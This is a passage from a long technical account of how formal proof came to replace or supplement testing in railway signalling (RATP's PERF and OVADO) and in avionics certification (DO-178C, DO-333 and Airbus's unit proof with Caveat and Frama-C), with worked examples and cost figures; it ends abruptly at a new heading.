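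The third edition of IEC 61508's software part will refer to this specification. According to *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, an entry in the standards catalogue Genorma, the new edition clarifies the requirements on formal methods throughout software development, and the final vote on it closed on 13 November 2026. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association says it expects the edition to be available in early 2027. The edition will keep the annex of graded techniques, so developers will probably still choose techniques from tables.

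### RATP loses the right to name its method

At the start of the 2000s, RATP began renewing the control systems of the Paris metro, and it wanted suppliers to use proof again. Only Siemens and Alstom were using the B method. Bonvoisin explains that European rules on fair competition in public procurement prevented RATP from requiring B in its tenders, which it had done in 1995.

RATP's tender documents instead required bidders to demonstrate safety with B or with another method that they could show had "equivalent proving capacity". Several suppliers responded with what Bonvoisin calls semi-formal methods, even though this requirement looks almost as strict as the old one. The mathematical models in these methods support automatic checks and code generation, but not proof. The suppliers used SCADE, a tool for designing control software as diagrams and generating code from them, or Petri nets,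 which are diagrams of a system's states and the events that change them.

He blames the procurement rules, the fact that EN 50128 highly recommended formal methods but did not require them, and the legitimacy that the standard gave to processes based on testing. When RATP negotiated with Matra in 1995, suppliers had no railway software standard that treated testing as enough. After 2001, a supplier could cite EN 50128, which allowed its existing process, and this made it harder for RATP, the most determined buyer of proof, to get it.

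RATP responded by making proof easier for suppliers to adopt, much as it had when it funded Atelier B. It developed and procured Prover Certifier, a set of tools that could prove properties of software even if the supplier had written it with a semi-formal method. It provided the tools to Ansaldo for the trackside train-control equipment of line 3, and to Thales for the computerised interlockings of lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. An interlocking prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. *Safety demonstration for a rail signaling application in nominal and degraded modes* describes the Thales work, which used proof tools designed by Prover Technology.

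In both cases, the proof had to fit around the supplier's normal software process. This made it easier for the supplier to agree and showed RATP that people who hadn't written the program could carry out the proof independently.

### How PERF works

From 2010, RATP did the proofs itself, using a method called PERF ("Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model"). It first used PERF to assess the on-board controller of line 5 and the train-control system of line 13, separately from the suppliers' own validation. Because RATP did its own proofs, it did not need a clause requiring suppliers to do them, so the procurement rules were no longer an obstacle.

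A PERF assessment has five steps:

1. A translator converts the supplier's source code or design model into a formal model of how the program runs.
2. Analysts write the safety requirements as precise properties.
3. They write down their assumptions about the rest of the system, such as what messages the program can receive.
4. A proof engine tries to prove that the program always satisfies the properties under those assumptions.
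5. If it finds a counterexample, another tool helps the analysts trace what went wrong.

Suppose a junction has two conflicting routes, A and B, and the program must never have both open. An open route stays open until the train has cleared it. In each cycle, the program opens A on request if B was closed at the end of the previous cycle, and opens B on request if A was closed. Tests that request one route and then the other will pass. The proof engine searches for any cycle that begins with at most one route open and ends with both open. It finds that if both routes are closed and both requests arrive in the same cycle, the program opens both.

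The analysts then have to decide whether the counterexample can happen in practice. Perhaps the control desk can never send two requests in one cycle. They can add that as an assumption, but someone must check that it is true. If it isn't, the program has an unsafe fault. One way to repair it is to refuse B whenever a request for A arrives in the same cycle.

The engine can now prove the property by induction. Both routes are closed at the start. If at most one is open when a cycle begins, there are three possibilities:

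- If A is open, the program refuses B.
- If B is open, the program refuses A.
- If both are closed, a request for A blocks B, so at most one can open.

At most one route is therefore open when the cycle ends, and the same argument applies to every later cycle. No series of tests could cover an unlimited number of cycles. RATP's proof tools combine this kind of reasoning with model checking.

PERF proves only the safety properties that the analysts chose to write, whereas the B method proves that the code matches its whole formal specification. PERF's proofs are also valid only if the translator represents the program correctly. But PERF works on software that suppliers have already written, in any language the translator can handle.

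### What PERF found and what it cost

According to Bonvoisin, every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed, early enough to fix them before commissioning. He does not report how many bugs there were or how serious they were. He also had an interest in the result, because RATP had developed the method. As with SACEM, a careful second check by another method might have found some of the same faults. Still, formal verification had again found faults that validation missed, this time in modern software and when suppliers had a European standard to follow. This suggests that ordinary validation can leave dangerous faults in a train-control system.

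Bonvoisin also reports that replacing validation tests with after-the-fact proof cut the overall validation workload by roughly 25%. A first assessment cost about as much as a conventional one, because RATP had to adapt its tools to each supplier's way of developing software and work out a suitable process. Reassessing the software after a change cost much less.

This makes sense because engineers have to work out what else a change affects and check that everything still works. Analysts using PERF already have the translator, the safety properties and the assumptions, so they can run the proof engine on the new version and concentrate on the proofs that fail.

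To illustrate how the saving builds up, suppose a first validation costs an invented 100 units by either method, and each later version costs 50 units to validate with tests but 25 with proof. If the software never changes, proof saves nothing. After two changes, testing has cost 200 units in total and proof 150, a saving of 25%. After ten changes, the totals are 600 and 350, a saving of about 42%.

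The railway standards make these savings more valuable because they make changes expensive. EN 50716 requires a safety impact analysis for every reported problem or improvement, even a minor one. Its maintenance rules also require records of retesting and, where the SIL requires it, a new assessment. An operator that keeps a system for decades will go through this many times. A supplier that doesn't have to maintain the software after delivery has less reason to invest in cheaper revalidation.

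RATP also needed experts in formal methods, who Bonvoisin recalls were hard to find until the mid-2000s. By 2016, universities were teaching the subject widely, and RATP and many railway suppliers had partnerships with specialist firms such as CLEARSY, Systerel and Prover Technology. RATP also had projects regularly enough for its staff to keep using the same skills. A buyer with only one project would have found it harder to justify building such a team.

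### Checking the data as well as the program

A program that has been proved correct can still use wrong data about the line. RATP had written special tools to check the data for SACEM and Line 14, but these became very difficult to maintain, so it developed a general tool called OVADO. It originally built OVADO for Line 13, then redesigned it in 2009 to work on different projects. By 2016, RATP had used it on Lines 1, 3, 5 and 9.

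OVADO makes two kinds of check, both written in the logical language of the B method. It checks that the data satisfies safety rules, for instance that every stretch of track has a positive length and begins where the previous one ends. It also checks that the supplier's tools correctly converted the original data into the form the software uses. Suppose the plans give a speed limit of 60 km/h and the software stores speeds in whole centimetres per second. The limit is about 1,666.7 centimetres per second, so a safe conversion must round down to 1,666, because 1,667 would permit a speed slightly above the limit.

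This is easier than proving a program because the data for a line is finite, so OVADO can check every item against each rule and report any that break it. The rules describe the railway rather than one supplier's file format, so RATP could use the same tool and method on different lines.

CENELEC highly recommends formal proof that data is correct at SIL 3 and 4. But as with the software itself, a supplier can comply without it, because neither approved combination of techniques for preparing data includes proof. One combination consists of tabular specifications, functional testing, checklists and formal design reviews.

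### From one program to the whole railway

Proving each program separately may not be enough if different companies supply them. For example, one supplier might prove that a train always stops before the limit it has received, while another proves that the trackside computer sets that limit behind the last reported position of the train in front. If the train in front can roll backwards after reporting its position, the two trains could collide. Both proofs would still be valid, because neither supplier had to consider that case.

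RATP had created this kind of system with OCTYS, a train-control product that lets it replace one supplier's on-board or trackside equipment with another's. But Bonvoisin writes that this flexibility, along with companies' ownership of their designs, made it very difficult to guarantee that the safety argument was complete.

RATP chose a solution that CLEARSY had already used on New York's Flushing line, which carries the 7 train. It relies on Event-B, a relative of the B method for modelling whole systems rather than producing code. Engineers write out the argument for why trains cannot collide or derail, including what each piece of equipment must guarantee to the others, and then prove that the conclusion follows. In the example above, they could not complete the proof until someone either ruled out rolling backwards or allowed a margin for it.

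RATP began a similar project for OCTYS in April 2016, before installing the product on more lines, including 6 and 11. In the longer term, RATP wanted to combine the two kinds of proof. It would use Event-B to derive each subsystem's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole railway, and methods based on PERF to prove that the suppliers' software met them. Bonvoisin called this RATP's "Grail" and acknowledged that many technical problems remained.

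## What DO-178C demands and what DO-333 lets proof replace

DO-178C lists objectives, for example that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, and leaves developers to propose how they will meet them. It has no equivalent of the tables in the railway standards, which show how strongly CENELEC recommends techniques such as formal proof. DO-333, its supplement on formal methods, sets out when a proof can meet an objective in place of a review or a test.

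### More objectives at higher levels

The number of objectives depends on the software's DAL. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

| DAL | Objectives | Needing an independent check | Structural coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every condition shown to affect its decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Every decision taken both ways |
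| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement executed |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |

Level E has no objectives. According to Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), DO-178B had 66 at Level A. Joyce, who helped draft DO-333, also points out that DO-178B is not a safety standard. It deals with whether software correctly implements its requirements, and other engineers have to make sure those requirements are safe.

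The largest jump in the table is from Level D to Level C. At Level D, developers do not have to test the program against its low-level requirements, and the FAA does not consider the source code part of the approved design. From Level C to Level A, the number of objectives rises by only nine, but the work grows much more, partly because of the independent checks and partly because structural coverage becomes harder to reach.

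Suppose a program extends the spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft stop after landing. It does so if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has either set the engines to idle or selected reverse thrust. One test in which the spoilers extend can execute every statement, which is enough for Level C. Level B also needs a test in which they stay in. Level A needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

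| Test | On the ground | Idle | Reverse | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | extend |
| 2 | no | yes | no | stay in |
| 3 | yes | no | no | stay in |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | extend |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the idle setting, and tests 3 and 4 only in reverse thrust. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests.

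Testers have to derive each test from a requirement; they cannot write tests from the code just to raise the coverage figure. They also have to test abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, testers have to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that DO-178B projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work, or seven-eighths of the budget. That figure is not specific to Level A, but Level A has the most demanding tests and the most independent checks.

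### A company that chooses DO-178C takes all of it

Authorities accept ways other than DO-178C of showing that software complies with the law, but if a company uses DO-178C, the FAA expects it to satisfy every objective for the software's level. If the company also uses formal methods, the FAA expects it to satisfy the objectives in DO-333 too, which it cannot use without DO-178C.

The company describes its approach in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide by the tool vendor AdaCore, says that the justification for a formal method typically goes into this plan, which the authority should receive early. The authority can then object before the company has spent much money on proofs, which gives the company some of the protection that a railway supplier gets from an approved combination of techniques.

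Companies can also keep their DO-178B processes for new projects, under conditions that EASA and the FAA share. The process must have no known deficiencies, must not have changed significantly and must already have produced certified software of at least the same level. If it includes formal methods, the authority must have accepted them on an earlier certified project. So a company that had won acceptance for its proofs before 2011 could keep its existing process, but a company new to proof has to use DO-178C and DO-333.

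### How proof got its own supplement

Under DO-178B, formal methods were only a possible "alternative method", and the applicant had to persuade the authority to give credit for them. This was harder because many of the verification objectives referred explicitly to tests. According to Military Embedded Systems, John Rushby wrote a thorough guide to formal methods for the FAA in 1993. But more than a decade later, applicants were still complaining that they had no agreed way to get credit.

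Joyce reproduces one of these complaints. Its author wrote that there were no objective criteria for judging a project that used formal methods, and that nobody had properly documented how to get a proof through certification. The author noted that IEC 61508 already recognised formal methods, but asked only that aviation's standard give guidance on what to do if they came up, not that it recommend them. Airbus had obtained credit for formal methods on the A380, but Joyce understood that persuading the authorities had not been easy.

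RTCA and EUROCAE began revising DO-178B in March 2005 and created a subgroup for formal methods. Duncan Brown of the engine-control company Aero Engine Controls and Kelly Hayhurst of NASA chaired it. Its members came from manufacturers such as Airbus, Dassault Aviation and Rockwell Collins, from tool vendors and research institutes, and from the FAA and EASA. Regulators who would have to accept proofs therefore helped write the rules for them. The full committee approved the supplement, DO-333, in 2010, and RTCA published it in December 2011. According to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a report for NASA, applicants could then get credit for formal methods without justifying them as an alternative method.

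The committee had little reason to make proof compulsory. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. That record leaves out accidents in which the requirements were wrong, but proving that the software met those requirements would not have prevented them either. The industry worried about the cost of verification and whether testing could keep up with increasingly complex software.

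### What the applicant has to justify

DO-333 follows the structure of DO-178C almost paragraph by paragraph and changes only what formal methods require. Developers who write requirements in a formal notation but verify the software in the usual way can ignore it. DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. The model can be a set of requirements, a design or the source code, as long as its notation has a precise mathematical meaning.

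The analysis must be sound, and the applicant must justify the claim that it is. Joyce distinguishes the soundness of the logic, the tool, any axioms the engineers have added, and their assumptions about the subject. He worried that it was unclear what evidence of soundness an applicant should give an authority. Some tools are deliberately unsound and skip difficult cases to report fewer false alarms. Engineers can use these tools to find bugs, but cannot use their results to claim credit for a property.

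The applicant must also list and justify every assumption behind each analysis. For example, if a proof assumes that an airspeed reading always lies between 0 and 500 knots, the applicant must show that it does, perhaps by verifying the code that rejects readings outside that range.

Models usually leave out some detail. This is acceptable if the model is conservative, meaning that anything true of the model is also true of the real software. An example adapted from Joyce's slides shows what can go wrong. A system turns on electrical power when it receives input x and turns it off on input z. Input y can also turn the power on, but the engineers want a simpler model without y.

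If the engineers just delete y, only x can turn the power on in the model. They can then prove that after z the power stays off until the next x, which is false of the real system. A conservative model would allow the power to come on at any moment while it is off. The engineers could no longer prove the false statement, but they could still prove that once the power is on, it stays on until z. A conservative model may also make some true statements impossible to prove.

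Finally, someone has to check that the formal requirement has the same meaning as the original in ordinary language. DO-333 leaves this to review or analysis. Brown and colleagues warn that the check may be difficult if the two versions are very different.

### Which reviews and tests a proof can replace

Reviewers normally read the requirements, design and source code and judge whether each is accurate, consistent and faithful to the step before it. If both steps are written in a formal notation, a tool can do much of this work. It can detect that two requirements contradict each other, or prove that a design satisfies its requirements. Proof is especially useful for requirements containing "always" or "never", which a finite set of tests generally cannot verify.

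People must still make some judgements. Developers often add requirements that do not come directly from higher-level requirements, such as how often the software should read a sensor. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and Brown and colleagues note that formal methods cannot show that there is a good reason for them.

DO-178B already allowed analysis at the stages where reviews were used, but it allowed only testing for the executable object code, the program that runs on the aircraft. The main innovation of DO-333 was to let formal analysis replace some of those tests. Some tools analyse the object code directly, for example to calculate the longest time a program can take or the most memory its stack can use. *Obtaining DO-178C Certification Credits by Static Program Analysis* describes how abstract interpretation can detect timing and stack problems, runtime errors, and data races,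 in which two parts of a program interfere by using the same data at once. But engineers usually have to work on the source code to prove that a program computes the right outputs.

Accounts differ on how much testing a developer could drop. Brown and colleagues, describing the draft in 2010, expected tests to remain the main way to verify object code. AdaCore, describing the published version, says formal analysis could satisfy every objective for object code except the one about compatibility with the target computer. AdaCore sells proof tools, so it has an interest in reading the standard as allowing more proof, and it concedes that the industry has little experience of replacing tests with proof. Both agree that developers must always run the program on its real hardware.

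### Four substitutes for structural coverage

Structural coverage measures tests, so it does not apply to proofs. The drafting group therefore considered what testers use it to find, which is missing tests, missing requirements and code that should not be there. For developers who rely on proof, DO-333 replaces structural coverage with four activities that serve the same purposes. The spoiler program illustrates each of them.

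For **complete coverage of each requirement**, the developer proves that the code meets it in every case and verifies the assumptions behind the proof. For the spoilers, a proof covers all eight combinations of the three conditions, whereas MC/DC needs only four.

The requirements must be complete, meaning that they specify an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output. Requirements that state when the spoilers extend but not what happens otherwise are incomplete. A tool can check that the cases cover every combination and do not overlap, and a person then reviews the result. But Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot find every missing requirement. If nobody thought about what the spoilers should do when a sensor fails, the requirements can cover all eight combinations and still omit that case.

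**No unintended data flow.** The developer shows that each output depends only on the inputs the requirements allow. If the spoiler command also depends on the cabin temperature, either a requirement is missing or the code is wrong.

**Detection of extraneous code.** Extraneous code is code that the developer cannot trace to any requirement. When a program is proved against complete requirements, such code can have little effect on the outputs, so the main thing left to find is code that can never run. Testers would notice this code because no test executes it, but a proof can succeed without revealing it because code that never runs cannot make an output wrong. It may still be a sign of a mistake, and a later change to the program could make it run.

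DO-333 requires people to look for extraneous code by review or non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain this unusual restriction with a result from the theory of computation that no tool can correctly decide, for every program, whether each line can run. A practical tool therefore either misses some unreachable code, which makes it unsound for this purpose, or raises too many false alarms to be useful.

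One of Joyce's worries about applying the supplement was unintended functions. Some members of the group could not see how to rule them out with the tools available in 2011. If the substitutes failed, a developer might have to do almost as much testing as before. Joyce attributed such worries to the group's wish to accommodate every established approach to formal methods instead of writing rules for one, and he did not consider them a shortcoming of the supplement.

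The draft also prevented developers from combining proof and testing to establish coverage of a single software component, which the group had concluded was impractical. Suppose a component has 40 requirements and the developer proves 38 but has to test the other two. The testers then need structural coverage of the whole component, so they will probably have to write tests for many of the 38 proved requirements too. Proving most of a component's requirements therefore saves much less work than proving all of them, so a developer who is unsure of finishing the proofs has a reason not to start.

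### From the source code to the running program

A proof about source code is useful for certification only if what it proves also holds for the compiled program. Compilers can contain bugs, and even a correct compiler may interpret the source differently from the proof tool. In C, for example, the result of adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined, so a compiler may assume this never happens and delete a check the programmer wrote to catch it. A proof tool that assumes the number wraps round to a negative value may prove that the check works, although the compiled program no longer contains it.

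RATP's coded processor could expose compiler errors on Line 14 while the trains were running. Aircraft developers who rely on DO-333 have to show beforehand that compilation preserves the properties they proved. Moy and Ledinot describe two ways to do this. Companies can qualify the compiler as a trustworthy tool, but they rarely do because it takes so much effort. They usually examine the compiler's output instead and show that the object code traces back to the source. They make this easier by avoiding complicated language features, choosing compiler settings that preserve the program's structure and using traceability analyses from the compiler's vendor.

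AdaCore suggests a cheaper method that uses contracts, which its customers write in the source code to state what each function must do. The program can check these contracts as it runs. Developers run the integration tests once with the checks on and once with them off, then compare the results. Matching results are some evidence that the compiler preserved the proved properties. But this method is still testing, so it can't guarantee that the compiler preserved them for untested inputs.

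### Qualifying the proof tool

Engineers also need a reason to trust the proof tool. Under DO-178C, they have to qualify a tool if it automates, reduces or eliminates a required process and nobody verifies its output. DO-330, a companion standard, describes how to do so at five Tool Qualification Levels (TQLs), from TQL-5, the easiest, to TQL-1.

As in the railway standards, the requirements are stricter for code generators than for provers. A code generator for Level A software needs TQL-1, while a prover usually needs only TQL-5. The prover needs TQL-4 if the software is Level A or B and the developer also uses its result to justify dropping another process. This favours developers who write code in the ordinary way and then prove it. A company that brought the B method to aviation would also have to qualify the translator that produces its code, or verify the translator's output.

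A tool is qualified only for a specific use on one project. AdaCore points out that a vendor can therefore sell a "qualifiable" tool but not a qualified one. Evidence from an earlier project helps, but each applicant still has to show that the tool suits its own process, so a vendor can spread only part of the cost of qualification across its customers.

When RTCA published DO-333, hardly anyone had qualified a formal methods tool. NASA, encouraged by the FAA, paid for two studies of the problem between 2014 and 2016. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes one led by Rockwell Collins with the University of Iowa. The team prepared a trial qualification package for Kind 2, an open-source model checker. It also tried having Kind 2 produce proofs for a separate program to check. Only that proof checker would then need qualification, and it can be much simpler than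 a tool that has to find the proof. According to NASA, the research company Kestrel Technology led the other study, with Honeywell among its subcontractors. Both were research exercises, so neither shows what an authority would accept on a real aircraft.

### NASA pays for worked examples

NASA also expected companies to need more help than DO-333 gave them. In 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce examples for applicants and certification authorities. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents these examples. Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins did most of the work.

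Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, in three separate studies, to a dual-channel flight guidance system. The system compares the aircraft's current state with what the crew has selected and calculates the pitch and roll needed. The second channel provides a backup, but the two channels have to agree on which one is in control. For each technique, Cofer and Miller showed what evidence a developer could produce for the verification objectives in section 6 of DO-178C, which covers reviews, analyses and tests.

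The examples made DO-333 easier to follow, especially for companies without Airbus's experience. But NASA states that they are not a complete certification effort, so they cannot show whether proof would have been cheaper than testing. An authority could also still ask for more than the examples provide. In 2011, Joyce listed several questions about theorem proving, including how to document a proof and whether to limit how many requirements one proof may cover. The answers depend partly on what authorities accept on real projects.

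### What a developer gains from proof

DO-178C does not reward a developer for exceeding its objectives. Level A software with proofs gets the same approval as Level A software with tests, and airlines cannot easily see the difference. The main commercial reason to use proof is therefore to avoid testing. The developer has to weigh that saving against the cost of writing formal requirements, finishing the proofs, qualifying the tools, checking the compiler's output and looking for unreachable code.

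Proof can save very little at Level D, because developers there do not have to test individual functions against low-level requirements or measure coverage. It can save the most at Level A. Suppose proof cuts the cost of verification by 20%, after counting the extra work it requires. If verification is half of a project's cost, the project becomes 10% cheaper. If verification costs seven times as much as everything else, the project becomes 17.5% cheaper.

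Brown and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the benefit of finding errors early generally outweighs the effort of building formal models, but they gave no figures. By then, Airbus had been replacing unit tests with proofs for eight years.

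## Why Airbus replaced some tests with proofs

Airbus adopted proof because testing was becoming too expensive as its aircraft carried more software. In *Deploying formal methods*, the Airbus engineer Randimbivololona (2004) shows that on-board software grew about 500-fold, from 23 kilobytes on the A300B to 12 megabytes on the A330 and A340. Tests were also poor at showing how a program handles abnormal inputs, or the most time and memory it could ever need. Airbus chose proof to improve its own process. No authority or airline demanded it, whereas RATP had required Matra to use proof.

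### Research before the A380

Airbus began its research in 1996. Its main partner for proof was the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, which had developed Caveat, a tool for proving properties of C programs. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, 1999) lists the company's requirements. Proof had to replace the most tedious and expensive tests rather than add to them, fit the existing development process, and be usable by ordinary software developers. The paper concluded that a week's training was enough for these developers.

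They tried Caveat on three pieces of avionics software:

- **Logic with 32 on-off inputs and ten outputs.** At least one output always had to be on. Caveat proved this for every input, whereas testers would have faced about 4.3 billion combinations.
- **Checks on files before loading them into a computer.** Caveat proved 20 properties, for example that the program rejects any file whose name is longer than 49 characters. Proof took about 20% less time than testing.
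- **Code that reads a hardware status register.** Caveat proved a property that Airbus would normally have tested on the real hardware.

The 20% figure is an estimate only for functions made mostly of "if" statements. Avionics code also suited Caveat because it has simple loops and small modules, and because the industry's coding rules already restricted the features of C that the tool could not handle.

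Airbus started moving the tools to the teams developing the A380 in 2001, and those teams used Caveat from 2002. By 2003, it was part of the company's normal verification process.

### How unit proof works

Airbus writes low-level requirements for each C function, and its engineers traditionally checked them with unit tests. Unit proof replaces those tests in three steps, which Moy and Ledinot describe:

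1. During design, an engineer writes the function's requirements as a contract. The precondition states what must be true when the function starts, and the postcondition states what must be true when it ends. The engineer also lists which inputs each output may depend on.
2. A programmer writes the function in C.
3. The proof tool extracts the data flow from the code, which an engineer compares with the design. The tool then tries to prove that the code meets the contract, and the engineer examines anything it could not prove.

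Consider a limiter, a function that keeps a command x between a lower limit lo and an upper limit hi. Its precondition is lo ≤ hi. Its postcondition fixes the result in every case:

- If x < lo, the result is lo.
- If x > hi, the result is hi.
- Otherwise, the result is x.

The programmer's code copies x into a variable r, sets r to lo if r < lo, then sets r to hi if r > hi, and returns r. The tool works backwards from the postcondition to calculate what must be true at the start for the result to be right. There are four routes through the code:

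| Input | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| x < lo and lo ≤ hi | lo | yes |
| x < lo and lo > hi | hi | no |
| x ≥ lo and x > hi | hi | yes |
| x ≥ lo and x ≤ hi | x | yes |

Only the second route gives a wrong result, so the condition derived from the code is that the program must not take it:

x ≥ lo or lo ≤ hi.

The precondition already guarantees the second half, so the proof is complete. It covers every value of x and every valid pair of limits.

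Now suppose the programmer copies the first check to make the second and forgets to change the assignment, so the code sets r to lo when r > hi. Given the precondition, the condition left to prove is:

x ≤ hi or lo = hi.

This is not always true. If the limits are −30 and 30 and the command is 40, the function returns −30 instead of 30, which could move a control surface fully the wrong way. A good tester would probably try a command above the upper limit and find this fault too, but the proof does not depend on anyone choosing the right test.

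When Caveat cannot finish a proof, it displays the condition left to prove and can help the engineer find inputs that break the property. If the code turns out to be correct, the engineer finishes the proof interactively.

### What the authorities accepted

The A380 project came before DO-178C, so Airbus had to persuade the authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative method of compliance with DO-178B. Such discussions were a normal part of certification. In *Formal Methods in Aerospace*, Wiels describes certification as a negotiation that continues throughout each aircraft's development, based on the existing standards but with specific points agreed in documents called Certification Review Items.

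*Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes what Airbus had to show to replace some tests with proofs. Airbus qualified the Caveat tool by checking that it gave the expected results on representative cases. It analysed the compiled code to confirm that the properties proved of the source code still held. Instead of measuring structural coverage, its engineers used proofs and reviews to show that the contracts covered all of each function's behaviour. DO-333 later adopted a similar approach.

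Unit proof has replaced tests for only parts of the critical software on the A380, the A400M military transport and the A350, according to Moy and Ledinot, who do not say how large those parts are. Randimbivololona identifies one such part on the A380 as the self-test subsystem of the flight control and guidance unit. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes unit proof on one critical A380 application and calls it competitive for "a certain category of software".

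Airbus also kept its later tests. Unit proof checks each function separately, using simplified versions of the functions it calls, so it can miss a fault that arises because one function's programmer misunderstood what another function does. Airbus was studying "integration proof", which would cover groups of functions together, but in 2009 Souyris and colleagues knew of no affordable way to prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements. They also pointed out that Airbus often develops a new computer along with its software, and that running the software on it reveals faults in the hardware. Cutting too many tests could delay the discovery of those faults.

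### Analyses that run without a written contract

Airbus also adopted three tools based on abstract interpretation, which can analyse a whole program.

aiT calculates an upper limit on how long a task can take. Flight-control software runs its tasks in a fixed order, and each has to finish on time. Suppose a loop runs at most ten times, and each pass takes either 40 or 100 processor cycles. A simple analysis assumes every pass takes 100 cycles and gives a limit of 1,000. If only two passes can take that long, the true maximum is 520, so allowing 1,000 is safe but wastes processor time. aiT analyses the compiled program using a model of the processor and memory controller, because the time an instruction takes depends on the hardware.

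**StackAnalyzer** calculates the most stack memory a task can use. The stack holds temporary data for the functions that are running. If a task needs 100 bytes itself and calls either a function that needs 80 or one that needs 200, Airbus has to reserve 300 bytes. Measuring stack use during tests could miss this maximum if no test called the 200-byte function.

Astrée checks C code for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading beyond the end of an array or calculating a number too large to store. Its developers adapted it to the control programs that Airbus generates from diagrams, where it produces almost no false alarms. Souyris and colleagues report that it could analyse 500,000 lines quickly enough for an industrial project.

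Astrée also supports unit proof, because Caveat assumes that a program has no run-time errors. Suppose the limiter's programmer writes the second check as r − hi > 0 instead of r > hi. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, so the proof succeeds. But on a computer with 16-bit signed integers, which stop at 32,767, a command of 30,000 and an upper limit of −10,000 give a difference of 40,000. On many processors this would wrap round to −25,536, so the limiter would leave the command at 30,000. Astrée would report the possible overflow.

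Only unit proof was a direct replacement for tests. In 2009, the tools stood as follows:

| Tool | What it checks | Use at Airbus | Seen as replacing tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat | Each function meets its contract | Operational | Yes, unit tests |
| aiT | Longest running time | Operational | No |
| StackAnalyzer | Largest stack | Operational | No |
| Astrée | No run-time errors | Being validated | No |

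Airbus still obtained certification credit for aiT and StackAnalyzer, because a developer can use an analysis to meet an objective without dropping a test. By 2018, Airbus was also using Astrée on safety-critical control programs.

### Replacing the proof tool

Airbus then had to replace Caveat, which had become obsolete by 2010. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) describes how the CEA and Airbus moved to Frama-C, a newer set of tools for analysing C programs. Caveat was proving 96% of properties automatically by that time, and Airbus wanted Frama-C to prove more. In the first trials in 2011, Frama-C proved less than 50%.

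The CEA's researchers improved the way Frama-C simplified formulas before passing them to a prover. On a set of Airbus modules, the success rate of automatic proof ranged from 35% to 100% in 2012, and from 90% to 100% in 2016. Airbus began deploying the new tool in 2017. Replacing a proof tool that already worked had taken about seven years, with a national laboratory doing much of the research. A company comparing proof with testing should account for the time and research needed to replace its proof tools, because it may have to modify and verify an aircraft's software for decades.

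### Targets, forecasts and results

Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus certification expert, say that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun proofs after a change. But *Formalise to automate*, a 2018 paper by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, reported that formal methods had improved Airbus's efficiency only to a limited extent. Designers still wrote most requirements informally, so engineers had to prepare the inputs for each proof by hand, and the tools did not work well together. Verification had reached about 70% of development costs.

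Airbus responded with a process called New Ways of Working. Designers write each function's contract in a formal language, and a compiler turns it into the input for either a proof or a test. For example, one function reports whether a data transfer is in progress, has failed or has finished. Its contract also requires it to read the hardware's status register exactly once, since the status might change between two readings. The tools generated the whole setup for the proof and then completed the proof automatically. In the software component containing this function, tools produced 78% of the design, code and verification data, and people wrote the rest.

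Engineers can choose between proof and testing for each function separately. If a proof is too difficult, they can test that function without rewriting its contract. A few failed proofs no longer force a team to test everything around them, which reduces one of the risks of starting with proof. Airbus also planned to use CompCert, a formally verified compiler, so that proofs about the source code would apply to the running program without engineers having to compare source code with object code.

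Airbus wanted the process to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. By 2018, it had not met this target and had no definite measurements of productivity. Brahmi and colleagues forecast a 50% productivity gain in those phases on the first two projects, and were "very confident" of reaching it.

Two years later, *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) presented results from three new products. About 60 developers had written 3,315 C functions and 230 routines in assembly language, which the proof tool cannot handle. They proved 98.5% of the C functions, or about 92% of all the functions and routines, and tested the rest. Developers had to write down what stays true on every pass through a loop for only 10% of the C functions, and 2.3% needed interactive proof. The projects kept to their schedules, the certification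 authority accepted their plans, and Airbus made the process mandatory for new avionics software it develops itself.

These results show that Airbus could use proof routinely with ordinary developers, each with 12 days of training. The slides give no cost figure. The closest is a 30% productivity gain over traditional methods, which *Les logiques de programmes à l'épreuve du réel* (Correnson, 2021) attributes to Airbus's experience report.

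| Figure | What it describes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time | Verifying one type of function, 1999 | Estimate from a trial |
| 75% lower cost | Design and unit verification, 2018 | Target, not yet met |
| 50% higher productivity | Design and unit verification, 2018 | Forecast |
| 98.5% of C functions proved | Three products, 2020 | Result, but not a cost |
| 30% higher productivity | New process compared with traditional methods | Reported second-hand by the CEA |

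The 30% figure is well short of the target. If it means that developers produce 30% more in the same time, the same work costs about 23% less, while a 75% cut would require them to produce four times as much. The CEA also supplies the proof tool, and Correnson's slides do not specify which parts of development the figure covers. Some of the gain probably came from generating documents, code templates and tests automatically, which Airbus could have done without proving anything. Still, Airbus must expect proof to be worth the money, since it makes proof mandatory for its own projects.

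### Dassault saves money on later releases

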